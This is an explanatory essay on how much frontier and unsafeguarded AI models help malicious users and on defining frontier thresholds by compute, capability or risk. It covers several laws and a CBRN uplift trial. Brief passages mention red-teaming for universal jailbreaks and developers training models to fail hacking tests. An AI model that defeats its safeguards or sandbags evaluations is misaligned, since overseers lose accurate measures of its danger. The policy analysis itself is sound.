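# How much frontier AI models and models without safeguards help malicious users, and why a frontier threshold is hard to define

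## What frontier capability, missing safeguards and uplift mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Since about 2023, governments and AI companies have attached extra duties to such models, such as safety tests before release and reports to a regulator. They worry that the most capable models might help someone build a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Applying these duties requires a boundary between frontier models and other models, and nobody has found one that everybody accepts. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists three rival ways of defining frontier AI: by comparison with the best existing models, by the presence of dangerous capabilities, and by the amount of computation used in training.

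The companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". An earlier version had "today's most advanced models", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that dropping "today's" lets the frontier move. The paper's examples of frontier models were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, which are no longer at the frontier.

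### Capability and safeguards

A more powerful model is not necessarily more dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, though public debate tends to treat the two as the same. Capability is what a model can do when it makes a full attempt at a task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help: trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. An unchecked model is one that a malicious user can run or query without working safeguards, whatever its capability.

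Crossing the two properties gives four cases. The examples date from the second half of 2026.

| | Safeguards in force | Safeguards missing or relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| **More capable** | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), on general sale | No openly available model known. Nearest case: Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic), mainly for vetted organizations |
| **Less capable** | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), on general sale | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |

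Anthropic, a US developer, sells Fable 5.2 to the public. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes safeguards that send many questions about hacking and biology to weaker models. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), organizations must apply for access through a verification program, though some business customers can also use the model inside a product that scans their code for flaws. Mythos 5.2 therefore partly fits the top right cell, but a criminal can't simply sign up for it.

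Opus 5.5 falls in the lower row by a fairly narrow margin. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, rediscovered 81.3%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was much further behind in July 2026 tests by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

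K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The scores therefore compare only capability, and don't measure how much of the US models' greater skill an attacker with an ordinary account could use.

Safeguards are also a matter of degree. Before releasing the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that defeats the safeguards for every kind of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. The fallback to a weaker model is a second defense. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the substitute, Opus 4.8, lacks the reasoning ability to complete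 the riskiest requests.

Many of the hardest cases involve open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that once such a model is released, the developer can no longer see how people use it or take it back. Anyone with the skill can retrain the model to remove its refusals and share the altered copy, so others don't have to repeat the work. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so at the frontier this danger comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

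"Open-weight" and "unchecked" mean different things. A model that a company hosts on its own servers with no filters is unchecked, although nobody can download it. Developers of open-weight models can also lower the capability itself, as Moonshot did by removing hacking material from the training of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released version scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a version without the cuts. The released version still outperformed K3.

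### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools, which are the baseline. Anthropic uses the word in this sense when it warns that its strongest models could give malicious actors help that tools such as a search engine could not. A model can contain a lot of information about a dangerous subject and give no uplift if a library has the same material and the user can understand it.

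Uplift is a comparison, so a model has no single amount of it. Suppose a novice and a specialist attempt the same harmful task, and the new model has no safeguards. The chances of success below are invented.

| | Internet alone | Internet and an older model | Internet and the new model | Uplift over the internet alone | Uplift over the internet and the older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | 2% | 15% | 20% | 18 points | 5 points |
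| **Specialist** | 60% | 66% | 70% | 10 points | 4 points |

The same model therefore gives an uplift of anywhere from 4 to 18 percentage points. The spread is wider when uplift is measured as a ratio. Compared with using the internet alone, the model makes the novice ten times as likely to succeed and raises the specialist's chances by a sixth, though the specialist remains far more likely to succeed. If the new model's safeguards pass every harmful request to the older model, the novice's uplift over the older model drops from 5 points to zero, even though the new model is no less capable.

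Researchers running a trial have to pick one of these baselines. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial in which the control group had the internet with every known language-model tool blocked, and the other group had the internet, language models and some training in using them. This is the first baseline in the table. It measures what language models add as a class and cannot isolate what this year's model adds to last year's.

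The internet-only baseline is also getting harder to maintain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) notes that search engines now build AI into their results, and that people in a control group can use a chatbot at home. In either case the control group gets some AI help, which tends to make the measured uplift too small.

Developers and researchers also don't all mean the same thing by "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used the term for the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human user in the comparison. The paper favors avoiding the term because it presupposes that access to AI makes people better at a task, when it may have no effect or make them worse. It says a sound claim specifies the people, the task, the comparison and the period. It also warns that an average effect near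 zero can hide a large effect on one subgroup. This could easily happen in a trial with many specialists and a few novices.

AI can help attackers in ways other than making a single attempt more likely to succeed. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between a higher chance that each attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to target richer and better defended victims. A gang that can launch ten times as many attacks does more damage even if its success rate stays the same.

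Marginal risk applies the same comparison to a model's release instead of to a person. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It depends on uplift, and also on how many people would try, whether they can get the model, and how much harm a success would do. Here too, the result depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world where attackers use no language models, relying heavily on historical rates and past incidents, and counts any risk that language models add as marginal. Bengio and colleagues include existing models in the baseline. In the invented example, the novice gains 18 points against the first baseline and 5 against the second, so two analysts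 could agree on every fact about a model and still report very different marginal risks.

### What a threshold measures

A regulator who wants to single out some models needs something to measure. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three possible measures, each less closely tied to computing resources and more closely tied to harm than the one before.

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the best-known legal thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Compute is a proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and capability is in turn a proxy for risk. Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can work out a model's training compute early, even before training starts.

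A capability threshold is a cutoff based on what a model is shown to be able to do, for instance in a test of hacking skill. It removes one of the two proxy steps, but the remaining step, from capability to risk, is still large. Risk also depends on how many malicious people have access, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly, rather than through proxies. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Under US aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to support a rule like that. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute thresholds to identify models that deserve a closer look, capability thresholds to trigger extra safety measures,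 and risk thresholds to inform where the capability thresholds should be set. More than two years later, that last use remains underdeveloped. Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

A model's training compute is the same whether or not the model refuses to help a poisoner, and testers who want to measure its full capability switch the safeguards off, as the two government institutes did. Only an estimate of risk has to account for both columns of the first table. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes more generally that thresholds center on what people can measure, even where the underlying risk is hard to measure.

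### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and vagueness

Any proxy produces two kinds of error. Over-inclusion covers models that pose no unusual danger. Maldonado (2026), in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes this as a tax, because developers pay for audits, risk frameworks and reports that protect nobody, and a regime meant for exceptional cases loses its focus. Under-inclusion leaves out a model that could do serious harm. A compute threshold can produce both errors at once, catching a huge model with mediocre hacking skill and missing a small one that learned to hack through distillation, meaning training on the outputs of a larger model. Raising the threshold reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion, and lowering it does the reverse, so a regulator needs a better proxy to reduce both.

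A frontier threshold is hard to define partly because "frontier" and "highly capable" are vague in the same way as "heap" in the sorites, a puzzle that ancient writers credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, so repeating the step leads to a "heap" of a single grain. Similarly, no single extra point on a test makes a model dangerous. On a smooth scale, there can still be good reason to draw a line somewhere within a range, though not at any exact point. People don't acquire judgment on the night they turn 18, but a voting age of 18 is better than none, and better than 8 or 40. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is at most a year behind the best. It admits that a single cutoff has problems, but holds that the exact choice makes little difference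 to its proposal for audits. This reasoning assumes that help to attackers rises smoothly with capability. If it jumped at some level, the jump would be a natural place for the line.

There are four main proposals for where to set the frontier threshold. One sets it at an amount of training compute, and another at what tests show a model can do. A third ties it to the current leading models or to the largest developers. The fourth judges each model by the risk it adds. Supporters of these proposals disagree about whether uplift grows gradually or in jumps, whether missing safeguards matter more than extra capability, and what happens to a threshold as models improve.

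## The case for defining frontier models by training compute

The European Union and the three US states with frontier AI laws all use a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defense of the idea in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that training compute is a crude guide to danger, but argue that regulators need an inexpensive and early way to pick out the few models that deserve close study, and that no other measure currently works as well.

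### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

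| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Over | Under |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Over | Over |

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design rather than a dense one, so each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, the formula should include only the parameters active on each token. If the trillion-parameter model used only 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under both thresholds.

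Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. One Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used for AI training in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at top speed. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice, since real training runs don't reach top speed.

### What compute offers a regulator

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate compute before a run begins, so the regulator can require strong protection against theft during training. Nobody can test the finished model's hacking skill until training ends.

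Training compute is linked to capability through scaling laws. Researchers have found that as training compute increases, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on useful tasks. Heim and Koessler admit that the link is imperfect, since some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly.

Large training runs are also hard to disguise. Companies that rent out computing power can check how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model, if the design and training method stay the same. A benchmark threshold is easier to game, because a developer could lower a model's score on one test without making the model much less useful.

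Finally, a compute threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price for chips and left out staff and earlier experiments, so the true costs are higher. Most startups and university groups can immediately tell that the rules don't apply to them. The US state laws add a revenue test for the heaviest duties.

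Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger fairly cheap duties, such as notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results should then determine which expensive safeguards are required, and a developer whose model proves harmless should be free to drop any precautions it took at the start. Regulators already use rough filters like this elsewhere. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society, though a platform with 44 million may be just as harmful.

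Using the compute threshold only as a filter makes the position harder to refute. A critic has to show that the filter misses too many dangerous models, or that something better is available equally early. One harmless model above the line or one dangerous model below it isn't enough, because any filter will make some mistakes.

### What the laws count

The laws agree on the basic measure but differ on where to set the line and which computation to include.

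| Law | Line | Computation included | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Unclear for fine-tuning | Rescinded |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 | Everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | In force |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | In force since January 2026 |
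| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | 10^26 and over $100 million in compute costs, or distillation from such a model | Not spelled out | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same wording as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Follows the California and New York model | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The US order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to notify the government about large training runs and share safety test results. Its separate compute threshold for biology was a thousand times lower than its general one. Heim and Koessler doubted whether the biology threshold made sense for specialized tools such as protein-structure predictors, whose abilities depend heavily on data quality. Such tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models,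 so many laboratories could fall under the rule. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The California and New York laws have no biology threshold because they cover only general-purpose models.

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users and the quality of its training data.

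California's definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. The law can therefore apply to a developer before training is finished. Frontier developers must publish a short report about each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with large revenues must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

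The law's wording is somewhat unclear about whose compute counts when one company modifies another's model. Lawfare, a legal publication, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If the law adds the original developer's compute to the modifier's, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by adapting a large enough Qwen model for customer service. If it doesn't, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could build near-frontier products on open-weight models and face little oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads the law as counting both companies' compute. Lawfare suggests counting the model's total compute but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer. This seems sensible, because a company that only tunes a customer-service bot has little information about bioweapons to give a regulator.

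New York's first version also covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments of March 2026 removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. The new definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word. Companies now have nearly the same definition to follow in both states, but neither law has a clause written for small models distilled from large ones.

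Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that borrows heavily from both, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law's main addition is a mandatory outside audit of the developers with the largest revenues. This makes mistakes in the definition more expensive, because an audit costs far more than notifying a regulator.

Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. In March 2026 the White House was urging it to override state AI laws, which could undo all three. A federal definition could also change California's threshold without overriding it, because California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. The department must also aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before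 training, and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler credit compute with nearly the same advantages, so the review is likely to favor keeping a compute threshold in some form.

### Distillation and reuse

The most important objections here would apply even if technology stopped improving, because two models with the same official training compute can differ greatly in capability.

Distillation is the clearest case. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, cites DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation is now common among leading developers because small models are faster and cheaper to run.

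Suppose the hypothetical trillion-parameter model from the first table generates 10 trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter student model on them. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which brings the student's total to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, over the EU's threshold. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, and including it would still leave the student at about a quarter of the state's threshold.

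The EU rule is easy to avoid, however. If the teacher generated only 1 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student would fall below the threshold in Europe too. Neither total includes the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher, although that training largely determines what the student can learn.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose two repairs. One is to lower the threshold tenfold for models that developers build by distillation or similar methods, to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the US. The invented student would then fall under the EU's rules but stay below the US threshold. The tenfold figure is also shaky. It comes largely from students that are up to ten times smaller than their teachers, and smaller students aren't always as capable. Nor does a single reduction fit every distilled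 model. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction, while another student model, MiniMA, needed 50 times less compute than its teacher.

Their other repair is to cover every student whose teacher is over the line, whatever the student's own compute. New York's deleted clause was a version of this, and it went straight to the problem. It would still have been difficult to apply:

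- The $5 million floor left room for argument. At the prices that Heim and Koessler and Pistillo and Villalobos use, training the invented student would cost somewhere between $4 million and $6 million.
- An outside company that trains on another developer's outputs may not know how much compute the teacher used, because developers often keep that figure secret.
- The definition of distillation in an earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher. Somebody would have to test both models to find out, and avoiding such tests is much of the appeal of a compute threshold.
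- The teacher had to be over the compute line itself, so a student of a student would escape.

Pistillo and Villalobos also worry about a developer that trains a huge teacher in secret, never releases it, and sells only the student. California's law partly addresses this. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases the model, and if the company has large revenues, it must regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments for using such models internally. But the student is still not a frontier model, so the company doesn't have to publish a report when it releases the student. If an unrelated company distills the teacher, the law doesn't cover the student or that company.

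This matters for misuse because a small student model is cheaper to run than its teacher, and cheaper to retrain if its weights are public. A criminal group that couldn't afford to run a frontier model with its safeguards removed might be able to afford the student.

Developers can also reuse earlier models in other ways. In kickstarting, a developer uses trained systems to help teach a new one a task, and the new one can end up better than its teachers. In one experiment, a kickstarted system matched the performance of one trained from scratch in about a tenth as many training steps. In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training, which saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, depending on the method. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the thresholds to match these savings. Much of their evidence comes from models far smaller than today's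 frontier, so how far to lower the threshold for a large model is largely a guess. Counting all the developer's training runs together, as the EU and California rules appear to do, is simpler and at least catches a developer that splits one big run into two.

### Compute that counts for more than its share

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. This made sense in 2024 because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, scaling laws described only pre-training, and many different companies might fine-tune the same model. They knew that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, but preferred to account for this by setting a lower threshold.

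Reasoning training has since weakened the case. It teaches a model to work through problems at length, using reinforcement learning, in which the model practices problems and receives rewards for good answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, though part of the gain came from o1 reasoning for longer before answering. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

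California and New York were therefore right to include reinforcement learning, but adding it to the total only partly solves the problem, because the total counts every operation equally and some contribute far more to a model's abilities than others. Suppose reasoning training adds a fifth to a model's compute. The model then crosses the 10^26 threshold only if pre-training used more than about 8.3 × 10^25 operations. A model that used 5 × 10^25 in pre-training would end at 6 × 10^25, well below the threshold, however much its abilities improved.

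Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive this from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute^−0.15. Cutting loss by 2%, which they treat as the smallest improvement distinguishable from random variation, then takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. The rule would exempt the thousands of people who make small changes to open-weight models. But it assumes that fine-tuning compute improves a model no more than the same amount of pre-training compute, and o1 is a counterexample. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the training that turned GPT-4o into a much stronger model would not have counted under the rule.

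Regulators could instead give reasoning compute a heavier weight, but nobody knows what the weight should be. Epoch AI notes that the value of reasoning training may depend on the quality of the starting model and of the reward model, a separate model that grades answers during training. Building a reward model can itself take a lot of compute, which existing rules generally leave out. Synthetic data raises the same problem. GPT-4o, a stronger model, generated synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, using about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The EU's rule would add that compute to phi-4's total without recording that it came from a stronger model.

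### Compute spent on answers

A user can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model answers, for instance by letting it try a problem a thousand times and keeping the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. The benefit then levels off for most tasks, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times the usual compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

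They would add this to the official total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that spent a thousand times the usual compute on each request would count as a 10^26 FLOP model, above the EU threshold. They concede that the rule would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where it could apply to hundreds of much smaller models.

A deeper difficulty is that the developer doesn't always control how much compute is used to run a model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can decide how long to run it, so the developer can't report a final figure before release. Pistillo and Villalobos find the expense somewhat reassuring, since a company with millions of customers can't afford to multiply the cost of every request by a thousand. But an attacker with one valuable target might find the price reasonable, and breaking into computers is largely a coding task, where extra spending keeps improving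 results for longest.

Tools also make a model more capable without changing its training compute. A model with a web browser and a place to run code can do much more than the same model alone. Heim and Koessler propose dealing with all such gains through a safety margin, setting the threshold perhaps ten times lower than current models seem to require. A margin would help with improvements of a predictable size, but it would also bring in many more harmless models. A margin large enough to cover the biggest savings in coding would mean abandoning the aim of regulating only a few developers.

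### Models below the line

The argument for using training compute as a first filter holds despite these objections. Epoch AI lists the faults of compute metrics but still thinks they can help regulators decide which models to examine. In 2025 it expected the most advanced capabilities to keep coming from the largest compute budgets, though Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. The proposed fixes are less convincing, although adding up a developer's own training runs is practical and worth doing. Adjusting for help from a teacher model, the value of reasoning training or the compute a user devotes to answers requires numbers that nobody can yet measure well, and each adjustment makes the total harder to calculate in advance.

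A better remedy is to add a second way for a model to qualify. In the EU, the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold of 10^25 operations. California's law has no equivalent. The state assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators narrowed the bill by excluding foundation models under the compute threshold. The final law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". For now, a distilled model with strong hacking skills and no safeguards falls outside the California law if its own training used less than 10^26 operations.

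## The case for defining frontier models by tested capability

A malicious user benefits from what a model can do, regardless of what it cost to train. Supporters of a capability threshold therefore want to define frontier models by their dangerous abilities. Testing a finished model avoids most of the problems with counting compute, since a hacking test can reveal a distilled model's hacking skill even if training it took little compute.

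A capability threshold can also cover each danger separately. If a model is good at hacking but poor at biology, its developer can spend its safety budget on stopping hackers.

### From a harm to a decision

Setting and applying a capability threshold takes five steps, shown here with an invented example.

1. **Name the harm.** A regulator worries that criminals with little training will use a model to shut down hospital computer systems.
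2. **Choose a task that stands for the harm.** Nobody can run the test on a real hospital, so testers build a copy of a hospital network and tell the model to take control of it.
3. **Set a pass mark.** The regulator decides that a model is dangerous if it succeeds in at least 10 of 20 attempts.
4. **Elicit the model's best performance.** Elicitation is the effort made to bring out the best a model can do. Testers switch off its refusals, give it hacking tools, try different instructions and let it work for a long time.
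5. **Decide.** If the model passes, its developer must take extra precautions, such as stronger safeguards or a limited release.

Each step involves judgment. The copied network may lack the staff who would notice an intruder in a real hospital, and a threshold of 10 successes out of 20 is as arbitrary as a threshold of 7. Because of the fourth step, a success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role that governments and companies expect.

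### A classified test of hacking skill

The US government chose to define frontier models by capability in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

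The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers can also help choose those partners, who get early access so they can make critical infrastructure more secure. The order rules out using any of this as the basis for mandatory licensing.

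Hacking is the only danger included in the order's definition, and training compute is not a criterion. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The White House said it finished the framework by the August deadline, but it didn't publish the result (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) notes that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but still not public. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source in a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, summarized the definition as the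 government telling industry "you know what I mean". The same article reported that companies had seen the final text at a meeting where they couldn't photograph it.

Outsiders have to guess which models the White House framework covers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, which is a different test from requiring a fixed level of hacking skill. On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), to obtain the rules. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished nine days later.

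If the reports are right, the framework also exempts open-weight models, although the order contains no such exception. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that this excludes the models that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary US scheme would have had little influence over Chinese developers anyway, and the government can test an open-weight model without permission once it is released. But the exception makes no sense on grounds of danger, because a model's hacking skill is at least as useful to a criminal when anyone can download the model.

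People who otherwise disagree about regulation have complained about the secrecy of the assessment. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't avoid the label, which comes from a benchmark "you can’t see or contest". Breaking Defense (2026) adds that developers may never learn the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

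There is a case for some secrecy. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive hacking tools, which it would want to keep private anyway. Developers could also train their models on a published set of hacking problems, or train them to fail it. These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but much weaker reasons to hide which skills count and roughly how much skill puts a model over the threshold.

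In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) finds a precedent in export controls. For decades the government kept its assessment methods classified but published the encryption key lengths that triggered its rules, so companies could work out their obligations. De Mooy wants a similar public screen for AI, based on compute or capability and followed by classified tests. Developers would also get written reasons and a right of appeal. This would fix the worst of the problem. Although the label is voluntary, it may have real consequences, since the government already used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days that summer.

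A public screen would also help testers decide which models to examine. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Testing every model thoroughly would be very expensive, so even a pure capability threshold needs something like the compute filter as a first step.

### A published tolerance for help with weapons

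Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights took nearly the opposite approach to the NSA's, publishing their pass mark and the reasons for it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. For every domain except nuclear, participants needed at least one relevant college course, and nobody could have completed a degree in the field. The 527 participants, whom the paper calls red teams, played the part of an attacker and wrote a plan. They worked in three arms of similar size:

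- The control arm planned for one day using ordinary internet search.
- The treatment arm planned for one day with the model.
- The crossover arm planned for one day using internet search, then came back for a second day and revised the plan with the model.

A panel of 67 experts scored the plans without knowing whether the model had helped. Some had technical knowledge of the weapons and others had studied or fought terrorism. They rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage and estimated its chance of success.

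The design measures two kinds of uplift. Comparing the treatment arm with everyone who planned without the model shows how much the model helps a person write a plan from scratch. Comparing the crossover arm's second day with its first shows how much the model helps improve an existing plan. The uplift counted as "material" only if at least one score rose in both comparisons. Each rise had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after correcting for testing many scores at once, and at least 10% of the score's range (10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%).

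The study also compared the experts' estimates with the record of real plots to check whether plans made with the model looked workable. For nuclear weapons, the task was to smuggle the material rather than to deliver a weapon.

| Domain | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery with the model | Benchmark from past plots | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical** | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
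| **Biological** | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| **Radiological** | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| **Nuclear** | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains, but in three of them the plans were not materially better than plans people made with a search engine. This is a good reason to measure uplift directly instead of inferring it from how knowledgeable a model seems. The differences between domains also support setting a separate threshold for each danger.

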